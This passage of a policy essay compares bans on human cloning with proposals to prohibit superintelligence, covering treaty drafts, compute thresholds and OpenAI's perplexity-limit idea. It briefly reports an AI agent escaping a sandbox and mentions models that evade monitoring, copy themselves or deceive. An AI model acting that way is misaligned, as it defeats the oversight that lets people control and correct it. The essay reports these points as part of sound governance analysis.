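These examples are stronger evidence against inevitability than cloning is, though AI Impacts has a serious doubt about them. Most of the benefits would have gone to the public, so it is unclear whether any company or government had an incentive close to their full value. AI developers, by contrast, expect to keep much of the value of their technology. Microsoft had recently invested $10 billion in OpenAI when AI Impacts wrote its summary.

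The other half of the criterion fits AI awkwardly. A superintelligence that killed everyone would kill its developers too, so a developer who expected that would have a selfish reason to stop. But the project also covers risks that the decision-maker does not believe in, and many developers may not believe in this one. Others believe in the risk but expect a rival to go ahead regardless, in which case stopping would not save them.

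The nuclear case suggests one way bans may have mattered more for cloning than the criterion implies. Reactors were getting cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers learned less and costs stayed high. Bans may similarly have helped keep cloning difficult, because doctors could not improve it by treating patients, as they had with IVF. A ban on advanced AI would start much later in the technology's development, and AI Impacts is unsure how much developers need to deploy their systems to make dangerous ones.

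### Companies that want to build it

In a 2023 online debate about pausing AI indefinitely, a supporter argued that enforcing the pause would not require a police state, because a taboo would provide much of the enforcement once people understood that AI could cause human extinction. The supporter pointed to human cloning as a comparison, asking how many human clones had ever been born.

An opponent answered that several well-funded companies were already trying hard to build AGI, and that to his knowledge this had never been true of human cloning. He was right, although there was one cloning company, Clonaid, which produced nothing beyond announcements. The supporter replied that eugenics had been popular in polite society until the Nazis. Eugenics does show that a taboo can defeat an idea with powerful backers, but in that case it took mass murder to establish the taboo.

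The opponent also doubted that many people would feel disgust at software, whereas Leon Kass could appeal to a revulsion at cloning that most of his readers already felt. The supporter thought people might come to feel something similar once AI-controlled robots took their jobs. That is possible, but anger about jobs would give people a reason to want protection from AI in general, and would not necessarily make its most powerful forms taboo.

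A taboo among scientists is another possibility. Climate researchers long avoided the subject of geoengineering, but after the editor of a major journal broke the taboo, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold in two years. So a small profession can keep a subject off limits, at least until a prominent member changes their mind. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo would work for AI, because many people have already built careers on the research.

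### Military rivalry

Armies have no need for human clones, because a cloned soldier would take as long to grow up as any other and might not want to fight. Governments therefore gave up no important military advantage when they banned cloning, but they expect advanced AI to affect the balance of power.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, it might last a couple of years. They therefore propose a coalition led by both countries, with inspections, export controls on chips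 and sanctions against anyone who tries to get ahead.

Aguirre responds to the worry about rivalry by arguing that nobody would win the race. If people cannot control a superintelligent system, the country that builds it loses control of its own affairs along with everyone else. Even if its makers could control it, other powers would see a threat to their existence and try to steal or destroy it. This is a good argument for an agreement, and similar reasoning helped to produce the arms treaties of the Cold War. But only leaders who believe that control would fail or that rivals would attack will find it persuasive, whereas governments could ban cloning without first agreeing on a forecast. Scher and colleagues conceded that, as of mid-2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

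### Copies

Each clone needs a fresh egg, a womb and nine months of pregnancy, whereas a developer can train a model once and copy it to any suitable computer. The opponent in the 2023 debate guessed that cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars, and argued that training AGI would eventually cost about one million. At that price, a single rich person could train an AGI and everyone else could use copies of it.

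A ban on advanced AI might have to work better than bans on germline editing have, because a single failure might be a disaster. AI Impacts observes that most technologies do harm roughly in proportion to how much of them people build, so two nuclear plants produce about twice the waste of one. One sufficiently powerful AI system, however, might endanger the whole world. He Jiankui's experiment was a failure of Chinese regulation, but it directly affected three children and their families, and governments had time to tighten their laws afterwards.

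Supporters of a pause answer that it would take effect before advanced AI became cheap to develop. Training the best models still takes thousands of specialised chips, which governments can track. This is a good argument for a ban that starts soon, but it gets weaker as training gets cheaper. Supporters also argue that when one country stifles an industry, research there often declines instead of moving abroad, because the skills and money are concentrated in a few places. This is less convincing for AI, because several countries already have skilled developers.

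### Products that people already use

Bans on reproductive cloning took away nothing that people already had, whereas businesses and consumers already rely on AI, and the chips it runs on also run video games. The most important difference is that, as Maas points out, cloning offered nothing to sell along the way. Someone who tried to clone a child in 2001 faced years of expense before the first birth. An AI company can make a profitable product at every step towards superintelligence, and the money each improved model earns helps to pay for the next.

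Aguirre would let people keep those products. He argues that they could get nearly all the benefits they want from systems below his limit, and that some of the most useful AI is far below it. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Aguirre's proposal resembles the British approach to cloning, which allows cloning for research but not to produce a baby. But a stem cell researcher gains nothing from a cloned baby, whereas an AI company usually expects to gain from a more capable model. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ask for limits on superintelligence but also say it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

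### The call for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. Cloning attracted a similar mixture of opponents, who could support the same ban without agreeing on why cloning was wrong.

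The institute also published a poll that found considerable support for banning superintelligence, which does not yet exist. In the poll, 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop it until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent "don't want a race to superintelligence", but this overstates the result, because the 95 per cent must have included people with no opinion.

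Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the 2025 statement, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only required adequate safety measures. The statement uses the word "prohibition", but he has a point that it differs from a usual moratorium. Bill Clinton's bioethics commission, for example, proposed a ban on cloning children that would expire after three to five years. The 2025 statement sets conditions instead of a date, and does not specify who would decide when developers had met them.

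The safety condition also raises the problem that Kass saw in cloning, where nobody could find out whether the procedure was safe for people without first trying it on a child. Cloners could learn something from monkeys, and AI researchers can learn from weaker systems, but someone eventually has to judge whether the results will carry over to humans or to superintelligence. If they do not, a failed cloning attempt injures a child and the woman carrying it, whereas a failed attempt at superintelligence might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

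### A line like the one at the womb

British law stops reproductive cloning by banning the transfer of a cloned embryo to a womb. This step is very well suited to a ban. It is a single act, so a court can establish who did it and when, and it comes after all the research that scientists want to do with the embryo but before there is a child to be harmed. Transfer is not especially easy to detect, because an illicit one would look like ordinary IVF, but a DNA test could identify a clone after the birth.

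Releasing a model to the public is only partly equivalent to implanting a cloned embryo. Release is a definite act that everyone can see, and researchers can study the model beforehand. But a model can do harm while still in the laboratory, whereas a cloned embryo in an incubator cannot. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain it. A company could also use an unreleased model to build a stronger one, and a thief could copy it. For much the same reason, Scher and colleagues want governments to act before anyone has trained a dangerous system.

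That would draw the line at training, which all useful AI also requires. AI Impacts points out that anyone can tell quite early that a company is building a nuclear power station, but a data centre training an AI may look like one updating a search engine. Inspectors would need a measure that separates dangerous training from the rest. The table compares the main candidate measures with the line in cloning law.

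| What the law would forbid | When an inspector could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a cloned embryo in a womb | At the transfer, or after the birth | It looks like ordinary IVF |
| AI able to destroy humanity | Never, safely | The only full test is the catastrophe |
| AI with particular dangerous abilities | After at least some training | The dangerous model already exists |
| Training above a set amount of computation | Before and during training | The same computation achieves more each year |
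| Training below a set perplexity | During and after the first stage of training | It misses later stages of training |

### Bans defined by outcome

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence would cause human extinction. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out "the destruction of humanity". Countries that joined would promise not to develop it "by any means".

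Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer, criticised definitions of this type in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025). She argued that if a law prohibits whatever leads to extinction, nobody can apply it until after the extinction. She pointed to nuclear agreements, which use quantities that an inspector can measure, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. She also thought an AI ban would probably copy the European Union's AI Act, which forbids companies to sell or use certain systems but not to develop them, and punishes violations mainly with fines, which large companies might just pay.

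Her objection is slightly overstated. Criminal law punishes attempted murder, so a ban could likewise punish attempts to build superintelligence. The draft treaty covers AI that *could* destroy humanity and forbids countries to "seek to develop" it. But an accused company would say it never believed its model was that powerful, and nobody could safely prove it wrong. British MPs made the same complaint in 2007 about a proposed test for hybrid embryos.

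The treaty draft addresses this by requiring governments to assume that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to create superintelligence. Lord Brennan's amendment to the 2001 cloning bill would have presumed intent in much the same way, and the minister objected that it would catch innocent scientists. The treaty's rule would catch innocent AI developers too, but they would know the numerical limit beforehand. In practice, the treaty relies much more on its numerical limits than on its definition.

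Hernandez would prefer to ban particular abilities, and her examples are self-copying without help, large-scale acquisition of resources, and systematic deception. These abilities are more closely tied to the danger than the amount of computation is, but a developer has to train a model before anyone can test it for them. Scientists in Australia face the same difficulty with embryo models, since they may have to make one to learn whether the law counts it as an embryo. Tests could start partway through training, which would help if the abilities appeared gradually.

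### Limits on computation

A developer can estimate the amount of computation in a training run in advance, and an inspector can check it. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller runs alone. Aguirre cites an estimate of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for GPT-4, 20 times the upper limit, so the agreement would forbid training that model again in the same way.

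The treaty draft on the book's website uses the same figures and adds a limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on further training of an existing model. To make evasion harder, both proposals would require international monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their theoretical speed, they would need about four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and two weeks to reach 10<sup>22</sup>.

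These numbers would not stay safe for long. Scher and colleagues cite research that found the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falling about threefold a year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could use 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to train a model that now takes 10<sup>24</sup>, and the owner of 16 unmonitored chips could do it in two weeks. Some advances are also sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed roughly sevenfold. The comparison with nuclear treaties fails here because the explosive power of 8 kilograms of plutonium does not increase every year.

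Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that would make training more efficient. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, and governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their plan is closer to Kass's position on cloning than to British law, since he doubted that a ban on transfer alone would work. His doubts have not proved right so far, but his reasoning applies better to AI, because a published training method can help every developer at once.

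Hernandez expected policymakers to choose limits on computation because it is easy to measure, and expected company lawyers to find ways round them. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, gave another reason to doubt these limits in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that most of the company's 2026 models had used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including some that were the most capable available at the time, and that better methods had contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs.

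### The perplexity yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring the model instead of the computation. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Perplexity measures how uncertain those predictions are. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing blindly among ten words. Lower perplexity means a better model. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which carries the same information.

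Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reported a proposal for AI companies to agree on a limit, based partly on perplexity, and not go past it until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A week later Altman and Brockman supported the idea and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They said that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. This is a considerable change for Altman, whom Karpf had criticised for treating advanced AI as inevitable.

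The limits would still not amount to a prohibition, because they would loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. They would be more like a licensing scheme with rising ceilings. Constantin notes that the two men did not say where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Earlier that month, Leicht (2026) had complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what "pacing" AI would mean or how it would work.

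A limit on perplexity does have an advantage over a limit on computation, because it also covers gains from more efficient pretraining, which lower a model's perplexity without using more computation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of the evaluator METR who preferred perplexity for that reason but doubted that it was exactly the right measure.

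Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but gave three drawbacks to using the loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets them out:

- The loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems or writing working code. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
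- Companies could cheat at almost no cost, by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same.
- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it, and found evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

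Kaplan suggested also tracking a model's overall ability after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and might prefer a measure that suits its own models, but the figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 are hard to dismiss. Kaplan's additions would make the limit better at catching dangerous models but much harder to specify. A statute could state a minimum loss in one line, provided that everyone used the same test text, but it would need pages to define how well a model evades monitoring.

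### Rules that name a technique

A limit on pretraining loss would repeat a mistake from the 1990 Act. Section 3(3)(d) banned only one specified method of cloning, so it did not cover the method that produced Dolly. Such a limit would likewise not cover capabilities a company gained through reinforcement learning. It might be worse than the cloning clause, because it would give companies a reason to switch to reinforcement learning, whereas the clause gave nobody a reason to prefer the method it left out.

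Scher and colleagues seem to have seen this danger when they drafted the 2025 treaty. They define a training run as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, including pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But a developer can make a model more useful without changing its parameters, for instance by letting it do more computation before it answers. They mention that OpenAI's o-series models already benefit from this, and worry that such advances could weaken their agreement.

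The treaty's general ban on superintelligence "by any means" is meant to cover whatever the technical rules miss. British law had a similar gap after the High Court's 2001 ruling, and the higher courts closed it by reading "embryo" according to the Act's purpose. They could do this because a cloned embryo was plainly similar to the embryos Parliament had in mind. A model just below the treaty's limits may also be similar to one just above them, but that would be true wherever the drafters had set the limits. A company could also fairly say that it had relied on them.

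In 2008 Parliament listed the embryos that a clinic may transfer, rather than those it may not. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for medium-sized training runs, with inspectors checking that developers use only approved methods, perhaps from a whitelist. A new technique would then be forbidden until somebody approved it.

This approach also forbids harmless techniques. British patients waited five years for mitochondrial donation after researchers asked for the regulations. AI developers invent new methods far more often than embryologists do, and most of those methods are probably harmless. The treaty draft would let a two-thirds majority of an international council make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. In an emergency, the head of a new agency could change the limits immediately for up to 30 days. That is much faster than passing an Act of Parliament,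 but it would give a small group of officials power over a large part of the world's AI research, whereas the list in the 1990 Act affects about a hundred British clinics.
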